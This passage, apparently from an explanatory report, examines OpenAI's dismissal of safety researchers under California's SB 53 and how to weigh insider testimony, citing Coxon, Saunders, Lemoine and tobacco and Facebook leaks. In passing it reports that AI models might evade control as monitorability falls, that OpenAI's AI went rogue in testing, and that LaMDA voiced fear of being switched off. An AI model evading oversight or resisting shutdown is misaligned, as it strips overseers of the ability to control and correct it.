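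The researchers would have a better chance relying on what they told people inside OpenAI. Korbak had looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability, and Balesni had discussed the subject with executives and board members. The executives presumably had authority over him, so SB 53 could cover those conversations. A model that people can no longer monitor might evade their control, which could amount to a catastrophic risk. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, and Wang may too.

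Dismissed employees would still need to identify a particular report and show that they had reasonable cause to think it revealed a danger or violation that SB 53 covers. A message saying that OpenAI was about to release a model without the monitoring its published framework required would probably be enough, but a slide showing that monitoring was gradually getting harder might not be.

Section 1102.5 expressly protects a report even when making it is part of the employee's job, which would counter an objection by OpenAI that such reports were just the researchers' ordinary work. SB 53 has no such sentence, but it gives its broadest protection to people because their job is to assess and manage these risks. It would be odd for a court to deny them that protection for doing their job.

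Korbak and colleagues did not describe a report of this kind. They wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to raise concerns and disagree openly, and they did not mention a suppressed warning or a complaint to a government agency. They may have complained confidentially, but based on what is public, the first element is the weakest part of any claim they could bring under SB 53.

Retaliation looks hardest to prove in Wang's case. The reason she says OpenAI gave her has nothing to do with a warning or an outside organisation, and the letter doesn't link her to either. If her account is right, OpenAI fired her over an accident that its own IT department helped to cause. That would be harsh, but it would not be retaliation unless she had also made a protected disclosure and it had influenced the decision.

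### Knowledge and motive

OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowing what the researchers had told its own executives. But the employee also has to show that the people who decided on the dismissal, or someone who influenced them, knew about it. Proving knowledge is much harder after a confidential complaint to the attorney general, because the confidentiality that protects the employee also lets the company deny knowing about the complaint.

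The timing does little to establish motive. OpenAI fired the three about a month after both METR's report and The Information's article came out, so the dates are consistent with either resentment of their part in the investigation or a search for the leak.

A jury might give more weight to OpenAI's explanations for the dismissals. Employers that invent a reason for a dismissal often change it later, and OpenAI reportedly gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang three different reasons. However, all three concern access to information or communication with outsiders, so they could be examples of the "pattern" that OpenAI described to Fortune. The company's public denial that it fired anyone for speaking out is harder to reconcile with what Balesni says it told him, unless the company meant that he had disclosed too much rather than that he had raised concerns.

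The treatment of other employees would be better evidence. Suppose fifty people at OpenAI had used disappearing messages to talk to outside researchers, and the company fired only those who had complained about monitorability. That would look very much like retaliation. If the company had also fired two engineers who had never raised a safety concern, the firings would look like enforcement of a rule.

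If OpenAI had to prove that it would have fired the researchers anyway, it would need clear and convincing evidence, not just a suspicion. Without the missing Signal messages, it might be unable to show what they told Greenblatt, although he could testify about it. OpenAI could instead try to show that discussing work in such chats was itself against the rules, if it had such a rule and normally fired people for breaking it.

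### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI may have been entirely justified. A frontier model's design would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and a well-meaning outside researcher may still have a poorly secured phone. Safety staff themselves warn that someone might steal a developer's secrets, so they can hardly treat rules against leaks as mere corporate self-interest. An employer can lawfully dismiss someone for breaking a legitimate confidentiality rule, even if that person has raised concerns.

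In 2024, Joshua Achiam feared that safety staff would decide for themselves which secrets outsiders needed to know. If the three did so, most companies would have taken some action in response.

OpenAI also has reasons not to publish its evidence. A detailed account could reveal the designs it was trying to protect, and errors in it could harm the researchers' reputations. But these reasons do not explain why Korbak received nothing in writing, and they would not prevent OpenAI from publishing the policies it says the three broke and the dates it adopted them. Publishing these would settle whether the rules were as clear as the company claims.

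### Twenty members of Congress ask for the evidence

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

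The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description doesn't match the statute, which does not protect that kind of sharing, or the researchers' own account, in which they were doing their jobs and disclosed nothing confidential. The lawmakers' questions were still good, though it would also have been useful to ask how many people outside the safety teams OpenAI had fired for similar violations. Safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so a company that enforced its rules neutrally might still fire a disproportionate number of them.

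OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers, and a letter from members of Congress does not have the force of a subpoena. Rep. Greg Casar had already met this limit in August, when he led a letter asking OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI sent some information, but Casar's office (2026) complained that the reply was insufficient and that the company had failed to release the logs.

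### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the security memo, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman. The public did not know at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

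According to Mowshowitz's summary, Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI's human resources staff had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He also said that in interviews before his dismissal, the company asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him, that is unusually strong evidence that the memo caused his dismissal. It would make the memo a contributing factor almost by definition. It would also defeat the defence that OpenAI would have fired him anyway, since OpenAI would have implied that without the memo he would have received only a warning.

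But Aschenbrenner could not have used SB 53, because it did not exist yet. Section 1102.5 would have required him to believe that the weak security broke a law. Under SB 53 today, a memo to the board might qualify for protection if he could connect the theft of a model to a catastrophe of the required size. The case would then depend heavily on whether a court believed his account of what OpenAI had told him, so employees have good reason to write such remarks down the same day.

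OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The timing looks suspicious, and the company presumably knew what she thought, but the reason it gave had nothing to do with information or safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies. A court would have to decide whether the accusation was true, whether OpenAI believed it, and whether it would have fired her for it if she had kept quiet about the launch. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. That seems slightly too pessimistic for employees whose disclosures SB 53 protects, because of how the law divides the burden of proof, but it probably didn't protect hers.

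OpenAI has twice fired safety researchers over information it said they should not have shared, and both times outsiders could not tell whether it was enforcing a rule or getting rid of critics. These cases therefore do not establish that the company punishes dissent.

### The effect on people who stayed

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. All three still know people at the company, so they may well be right, but they have an obvious interest in saying so. Comparing the number of concerns staff raised internally before and after 1 October would be more informative, but only OpenAI could do that.

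Some employees have kept talking to reporters anonymously about the safety of unreleased models. This fits the claim that people are afraid, although the then-current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter also did so anonymously. The dismissals may have made staff less willing to send candid messages to outside evaluators under their own names. Anonymous remarks to a newspaper are a poor substitute for such messages, because an evaluator could have checked the technical details.

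Even a lawful dismissal can frighten staff. An engineer who hears that OpenAI fired Korbak over METR, and doesn't know what he did wrong, may reasonably decide to tell METR as little as possible. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without discussing anyone's dismissal, and the guidance would help staff whichever side is right about what happened in October.

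### Why the proof is in the employer's files

OpenAI holds almost all the evidence that could show why it fired the researchers. The researchers know what they did and what the company told them, but they do not have managers' messages about dismissing them, the investigators' notes, earlier versions of the policies, or records of how OpenAI treated other people. They would probably need discovery to prove motive.

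A fired employee already has an injury to sue over, unlike a member of the public who fears a future catastrophe. The employee's complaint would still need enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss, and a protected report followed by a manager's remark suggesting retaliation might be sufficient.

Discovery in such a case might also reach some safety records. An employee who has to show reasonable cause to believe a model was dangerous can argue that the company's test results are relevant. The company could try to keep those results out by conceding the belief was reasonable and disputing only the reason for the dismissal. It could also claim privilege over an investigation by its lawyers, though it might then struggle to rely on that investigation in its defence.

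The public may see none of this if the employee has signed an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators usually hold hearings in private and allow less discovery than judges do, and journalists have no public court file to read. Sayidali and colleagues say companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view, and the federal whistleblower proposals would bar employers from imposing them in advance. Devin Kim's allegations against xAI are public largely because he made them in a court complaint.

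A settlement can end a public case just as quietly. SB 53 would not prevent a developer from paying a dismissed employee not to talk to the press. The more embarrassing its internal messages were, the more it would be willing to pay. So the retaliation cases that reach a public trial may well be the ones in which the company had the least to hide.

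## How far an insider's word can be trusted

Outsiders usually have to judge an insider's account without seeing the company's records. An account deserves most trust where it describes a particular event the insider saw, and least where it predicts the future. A second insider who tells the same story makes it much more credible only if they did not hear it from the first.

### Facts, judgements and forecasts

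An insider who says that a manager told staff to skip a weapons test is making a factual claim, since the manager either said this or didn't.

An insider who says "the company does not test its models carefully enough" is making a judgement. It rests partly on facts the insider may know well and partly on a standard for how much testing is enough, so two honest employees who watched the same test could disagree. An investigator can often learn more by asking for the facts behind the judgement, such as how many days the testing team requested and how many it got.

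An insider who says "the company will lose control of a model within five years" is making a forecast. The insider knows more than most people about what the newest models can do, but the outcome also depends on rivals, governments and future research.

### What makes a witness reliable

The reliability of an account depends on whether the witness saw the event, could understand it, believes what they say, remembers it correctly and gains by saying it. It also depends on why the witness spoke when others did not.

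People often overlook whether a witness has first-hand knowledge. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face break-in. He may well be right, but he left OpenAI more than two years before the break-in, so he was passing on what others had reported. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the same hearing that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by emailing Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Turner knows first-hand what he sent, and the email would prove it. Second-hand accounts can still have large effects. The directors who removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 relied partly on them.

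An insider's competence varies from claim to claim. A security engineer can tell whether someone could get around an access control, but may have no idea whether a test for biological weapons risks was adequate.

A witness who gives up money or a career to speak is probably sincere. The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the witness is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

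John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, testified to the Senate in 1973 about his conversations with Nixon on the Watergate cover-up, shortly before the public learned that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the transcripts in *John Dean's Memory* (1981). Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, but he got almost every detail of one crucial meeting wrong, attributed remarks to Nixon that Nixon had not made, and exaggerated his own importance. So an insider may be more reliable about what management was doing than about anyone's exact words. This is a reason for some caution about what the researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 say the company told them, although they published their account about a week after the dismissals.

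Incentives can distort an account in either direction. A former employee may own shares in the company, work for a rival, or run an organisation that depends on public concern about AI. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal by the city council's speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a report. This would give whistleblowers a reason to exaggerate, but also to bring proof, since they would earn nothing if their report led to no fine.

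Selection is easier to overlook because it concerns the people who say nothing. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of making an alarming accusation by mistake. The chance of at least one such accusation in a year is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%, even if the company has done nothing wrong. An accusation of recklessness from someone at a large company is therefore very weak evidence by itself. The details of the accusation, and whether the accuser was in a position to know them, matter much more.

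### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and later signed the June 2024 letter. That September he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee why he had resigned. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) contains one allegation that an investigator could have used immediately. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

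This is a factual claim about a place where he worked, and lying to a Senate committee is a crime. But he did not give dates or say whether he found the vulnerabilities himself or heard about them from a colleague. OpenAI's records of access permissions and security repairs could probably confirm or refute the claim. He said only that people could have stolen GPT-4, so the company could not rebut him by pointing out that nobody had.

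Leopold Aschenbrenner had also written a memo to OpenAI's board complaining about weak security, which seems to support Saunders. But both men worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, so they might have learned of the problem from the same colleague. The memo would be much stronger support if they had noticed the problem separately.

Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities. That is a judgement, and he did not name the launches he meant. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, which would be a good example, but Saunders had left about three months before that launch.

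It is easier to check his claim that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the company's allocation records would show whether the team received it, though not why each person left.

He overstated one claim about public information. He said OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. OpenAI reported that its model ranked only in the 49th percentile under the contest's usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, and passed the gold threshold when allowed 10,000. The error is small and does little to undermine what he said about security, which he was much better placed to know, but it is a good reason to prefer the original document wherever one exists.

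Finally, Saunders thought it "plausible" that someone could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, in as little as three years, by September 2027. He gave no probability, so a longer wait would not prove him wrong. His forecast is still evidence that people close to the work took short timelines seriously in 2024.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

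Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He made further claims in an interview the next day (described by Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*) and at the New York hearing in October.

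*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports what the researcher said about each company. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the researcher's posts about what people in the industry believe. His main statements vary widely in how far anyone could check them.

| Coxon's statement | Kind | What could check it | Source |
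|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Mostly fact | Records of who reviewed each change and how long they took | Stan |
| Executives sound calm in the press but express fear in private | Fact | The executives' testimony or private messages | Marcus |
| OpenAI's staff have not deeply absorbed what is at stake | Judgement | An anonymous staff survey, roughly | Nolan |
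| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Nothing, until people agree on a standard | Nolan |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | Forecast | Future models | Associated Press |
| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast | Nothing that would arrive in time to help | Stan |

The statement about code is the most useful to an investigator. Software companies normally record who approved each change and when, so an official with a subpoena could check whether reviewers were approving long changes within seconds. Coxon would have seen this on his own teams, though perhaps not across both companies.

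According to Mills, he also volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what racing would lead it to do. This admission weakened his case, and people who are making up a grievance rarely concede this much. It also means that, for Anthropic at least, "neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgement about taking part in the race rather than a report of misconduct he witnessed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he never called either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under.

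Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, in answer to sceptics who suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but it is hard to say which way that would bias him, because frightening warnings could raise its value or lead to strict regulation that would probably lower it.

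His critics mostly attacked him on weaker grounds. Some said he had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. Marcus rejects the false claims about his tenure and suggests they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Others noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog. The timing suggests that he planned the publicity, as many whistleblowers do, but it has no bearing on whether his claims are true. His short time at Anthropic is a fairer objection, because in four months in pretraining he would not have seen much of how the company decides to release a model.

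Two Anthropic employees soon backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far smarter than people to do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

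Their replies strongly support Coxon's claim about what people in the industry believe, since each man knows what he himself believes. They are much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks have read many of the same arguments and seen many of the same models, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserves more trust than his 10% estimate, because the head of alignment science would almost certainly know if a plan existed.

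Insiders' forecasts also vary a lot. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Coxon thinks losing control is more likely than not. These are different events, which explains part of the spread, but access to the companies has not led insiders to agree on one number. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that when Menin asked developers' representatives at the hearing to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that the number did not matter.

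Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon can tell us how people inside the companies think but has no special expertise in how AI could wipe out humanity. That seems mostly right. But whether researchers know how to control a superhuman model is a technical question, and insiders' opinions on it should count for more than Marcus allows.

The forecast is a poor reason to dismiss everything else Coxon says, though some people do. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That is an understandable rule for busy legislators, but Anthropic's own head of alignment science holds a view similar to Coxon's, so the prediction does not mark him out as eccentric. An investigator could also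 check his statement about code review without having any opinion about extinction.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Robinson's job put him closer to safety decisions than Coxon's did, so his judgement probably deserves more weight. The main fact he cited, that OpenAI had failed to stop its AI from going rogue in testing, was already public. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving monitoring and working more with outside testers.

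### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was probably wrong that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feelings, even though he met several of the usual criteria for a good witness. He began testing LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2021, told his managers he had come to believe it was sentient, and took the story to the Washington Post in June 2022. Google put him on leave, then fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

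Lemoine had talked to LaMDA himself, seemed sincere, and had faced consequences for speaking out. He published a transcript, which he said he had edited together from several sessions. In it, the model's output includes claims to be a person and to fear being switched off.

Lemoine knew first-hand what LaMDA wrote, but his access could not establish his conclusion that it was sentient. LaMDA had been trained on enormous amounts of human conversation, and he asked it leading questions, including one that assumed it wanted people to know it was sentient. It would very likely have produced such answers whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript is almost no evidence either way.

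Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but most outside researchers agreed with it. Lemoine did inadvertently show the public that by 2022 Google had a chatbot fluent enough to persuade one of its own engineers that it was a person.

### The staff letter about Q*

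Five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had earlier written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the letter was one factor in the dismissal. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who had supposedly written it did not respond to questions. The Verge then quoted another anonymous source who said the board had never received such a letter.

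Later evidence supports only some of the story's claims. Q* existed. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" when an interviewer asked about it, and Reuters later reported that the project had become Strawberry, which OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024. The researchers were also right that the work was important, since o1 was much better at mathematics and programming than OpenAI's earlier models. But nobody has published the letter, and the former directors who later explained why they removed Altman did not give it as a reason.

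Even a reader who knew in November 2023 that the sources were generally trustworthy could not have told which of these claims to believe. Someone who worked on Q* would know it existed but might only have heard about the letter. Someone who helped write the letter would know what it said but not whether any director had read it. Reuters had two sources, but if both had heard about the letter from the same colleague, it effectively had only one source for the letter.

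### What studies of corporate whistleblowers found

Researchers have studied whistleblowing about fraud much more closely than whistleblowing about AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for small amounts. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

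"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The paper attributes much of the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. So insiders find things that professional monitors miss, and money seems to bring more of them forward.

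However, the 17% is the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed. It doesn't measure how often employees' accusations were true, which someone judging Coxon or Saunders would want to know.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports to internal hotlines at publicly traded American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. This does not prove that reporting prevents lawsuits, since well-run companies may encourage both reporting and good behaviour. But it would be a mistake to treat a large number of internal reports at an AI developer as a sign that it is unusually dangerous.

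They also found, surprisingly, that managers were nearly 50% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Perhaps people pass on a rumour only when it seems solid, whereas many first-hand reports are personal grievances that nobody else witnessed. "Substantiated" means only that the company's own investigators agreed with the report. Still, the result is a good reason not to dismiss an account merely because it is second-hand.

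False Claims Act suits have clearer outcomes. The Justice Department investigates each one and decides whether to join it. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who studied thousands of these suits, found that the department joins roughly a quarter. About nine in ten of those produce a payment, compared with about one in ten of the rest, so roughly 30% succeed overall. That figure is only a rough guide to how many were sound, because some companies settle weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial, and some whistleblowers who are right cannot afford to continue without the government.

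Sending a tip to the SEC is free, and few tips lead to an award. In the 2024 financial year, the agency received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Excluding those two people's tips, it received more than 200 for each whistleblower it rewarded. Many of the tips that earned no award may have been accurate but concerned violations too small to qualify, or repeated what the SEC already knew.

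Larger rewards may not attract weaker accusations. In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American courts whose rulings had made False Claims Act suits more or less lucrative. Where whistleblowers could expect more money, they filed more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them. This is modest evidence for New York's proposal, although it would reward only reports of violations and would do nothing for an employee worried about lawful conduct.

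None of these percentages measures how often AI insiders are right. By the time someone reports a fraud, it has usually already happened. It breaks a known law and leaves a trail of payments, so a court or an auditor can eventually determine who was right. Many safety concerns are about legal conduct and harm that may never happen. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the employee who objected may still have been right, because a disaster with a 5% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. Lawyers also turn away weak False Claims Act cases because they are normally paid only if they win, whereas nobody screens a resignation post on X.

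### How much one account should change a reader's mind

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer secretly skipped a weapons test it had promised to run, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the developer skipped the test than if it didn't.

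An employee on the testing team now says the company skipped the test. The reader thinks there was a 40% chance of hearing this from her if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, a ratio of 4. She could be wrong if, for example, another team ran the test without telling her.

A colleague then repeats the story, having heard it from her. He would probably repeat it whether or not it was true, say 60% of the time if it is true and 50% if it is false, so his likelihood ratio is only 1.2. If he had instead seen the unused testing equipment himself and never spoken to her, his ratio might also be 4.

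| Evidence | Calculation | Probability that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/4 = 0.25 | 20% |
| One employee's account | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Her account, repeated by a colleague | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | About 55% |
| Her account, confirmed by an independent witness | 1 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| One authenticated document and no witness | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | About 83% |

The document might be a release checklist with the test marked "waived". Its ratio is only 20 because the company could have changed its mind and run the test after all. On these numbers, it is slightly stronger evidence than two independent witnesses, whose ratios multiply to 16.

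The starting probability matters as much as the witness. A reader who began at 2%, perhaps because the developer had always kept such promises, would reach only about 8% after the first employee's account. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same testimony and still disagree, and they might both do better to look for a document than to argue about the witness's character.

### What silence is worth

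Readers also have to judge a developer that nobody has accused. We can again start with a 20% chance that it skipped the test and assume for simplicity that no one would make a false accusation. If a skipped test would lead to a public report only 10% of the time, a guilty company would go unreported 90% of the time and an innocent one always would. The probability of guilt when there is no report is then (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. If a skipped test would lead to a report 70% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%, which is real reassurance.

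The lower figure seems closer to the truth for most AI safety conduct. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud ever comes to light by any route, and employees expose only some of that. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under much closer scrutiny. A skipped safety test would probably come to light even less often, because it need not break a law or cost anybody money.

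OpenAI's old exit agreements kept critics quiet, which made insiders' silence weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. Fear of dismissal still has the same effect. California's SB 53 probably makes employees more likely to report problems, but the reports are confidential, so the public hears nothing whether or not they do. Silence is also weaker evidence when few people would know about a problem. If three managers waived a test in a private meeting, the lack of complaints would be almost no evidence that the test was run. But hundreds of engineers would notice if a company stopped reviewing its code, and it would be surprising if none of them ever mentioned it.

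A critic's explicit denial of having seen misconduct is stronger evidence than silence. Coxon had quit, was free enough to accuse Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and had every reason to mention any misconduct he had seen. His statement that he had not seen the company compromise safety is therefore modest evidence in its favour, limited mainly by how little he could have seen in four months.

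## Insiders who bring documents out with them

An insider who copies a company's records gives outsiders evidence that does not depend on the insider's memory. Readers can quote a leaked document and often confirm that it is genuine, as they could with the OpenAI exit papers that executives had signed. But the leaker chooses which documents to release, and nobody forces the company to supply the rest.

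Whether a partial set of documents is enough depends on the claim. One genuine memo can prove that a company's scientists had warned of a danger by a certain date, even if the company can produce many reassuring memos. Showing how often managers ignored such warnings requires something close to the full set.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

In 1988 Merrell Williams became a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that represented the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. According to Weiner (1996), in *The Cigarette Papers*, his job was to classify company documents for use in defending smoking lawsuits. He came to believe he was helping to hide a fraud, and secretly copied some of the documents. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of 4,000 pages with the return address "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who encourages children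 to smoke. Newspapers and members of Congress also got copies.

A month earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive. In *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), Glantz and his colleagues compared this position with the leaked papers and some from other sources. They found that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), had recognised more than 30 years before that nicotine was addictive. A companion article, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), found that employees had studied and discussed nicotine's effects from 1962 to 1984.

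The papers also showed lawyers steering scientists away from certain research. Glantz and his colleagues argued that a company that really doubted the dangers would have had no reason to fear new studies. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a company might doubt a danger and still worry about how a jury would read an ambiguous result.

Brown & Williamson accidentally authenticated the papers in February 1995, when its lawyers inspected them at the university library, declared them stolen and demanded them back. Glantz said this settled whether they were genuine, because a company can hardly claim papers as its property and also call them forgeries. The company then sued. The university replied that the library held only copies, so nothing was missing from the company's files. In June the California Supreme Court refused to suppress the papers.

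Williams had reasons to pick the most damaging papers. He had smoked the company's cigarettes for almost 30 years, had a quintuple heart bypass in 1993 and then sued the company over his illness. McDermott (2002), in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*, accuses him of trying to extort money from the company. McDermott, who represented the rival company R.J. Reynolds, adds that lawyers suing the industry later gave Williams a job, a loan for a house and help buying a boat. Williams's lawyer described the talks as settlement negotiations in which Williams would have kept the papers secret in return for cash. Both accounts are reasons to wonder what he left in the files, though they don't change what company scientists wrote in the 1960s.

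Later lawsuits largely answered that question. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) describe Minnesota's case against the industry, in which they represented the state. Discovery produced about 35 million pages, roughly 8,750 times as many as were in Glantz's box. These documents confirmed the main conclusion and showed that it also applied to other companies. In 1958, for example, three British scientists visited American tobacco companies and reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking caused lung cancer.

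A special master, an official the judge had appointed to examine disputed documents, also found that the companies had probably agreed among themselves to avoid or limit research on smoking and health. Papers from one company's law firm could hardly have established such an agreement.

### Wigand's testimony

Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until 1993, is best known for the sworn deposition he gave in November 1995 in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. The court sealed it, but someone leaked it to the *Wall Street Journal*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports his two most serious allegations. He said that Thomas Sandefur, the company's former chairman, had lied when he told Congress he believed nicotine was not addictive, and that a company lawyer had deleted 12 pages from minutes about research on a safer cigarette.

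The company's lawyers responded mostly by attacking his character, including with allegations of shoplifting and spousal abuse. Brenner (1996) reports in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* that the company's law firm hired a public relations man to spread such charges. The *Journal* investigated them and found "scant evidence", according to a CBS transcript on the US government's govinfo site.

Attacking Wigand made tactical sense because much of his evidence depended on whether people believed him. His claim about Sandefur concerned another man's private beliefs. Wigand recalled Sandefur saying that "we're in the nicotine delivery business", which is suggestive but doesn't quite admit that nicotine is addictive. The company's lawyers had not yet cross-examined Wigand when his deposition leaked, but they confirmed that the company had once used the additive coumarin, as he had said, while insisting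 that the amount was safe.

Testimony has a large advantage over documents because a witness can explain what the documents leave out. If Wigand was right about the minutes, the final version would have looked complete to anyone who received a leaked copy. Only someone who had attended the meeting or seen the earlier draft would have known to ask for the other 12 pages.

### Haugen's Facebook files

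Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in May 2021. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." She gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September, and her lawyers sent complaints to the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

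Facebook did not deny that the slide was genuine. It published two of the slide decks with notes explaining that the figure covered only girls who had reported problems with body image. If half of all girls had such problems, for instance, one in three of that group would be one in six of all girls. Facebook added that its researchers had asked about twelve kinds of difficulty, and that for the other eleven, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

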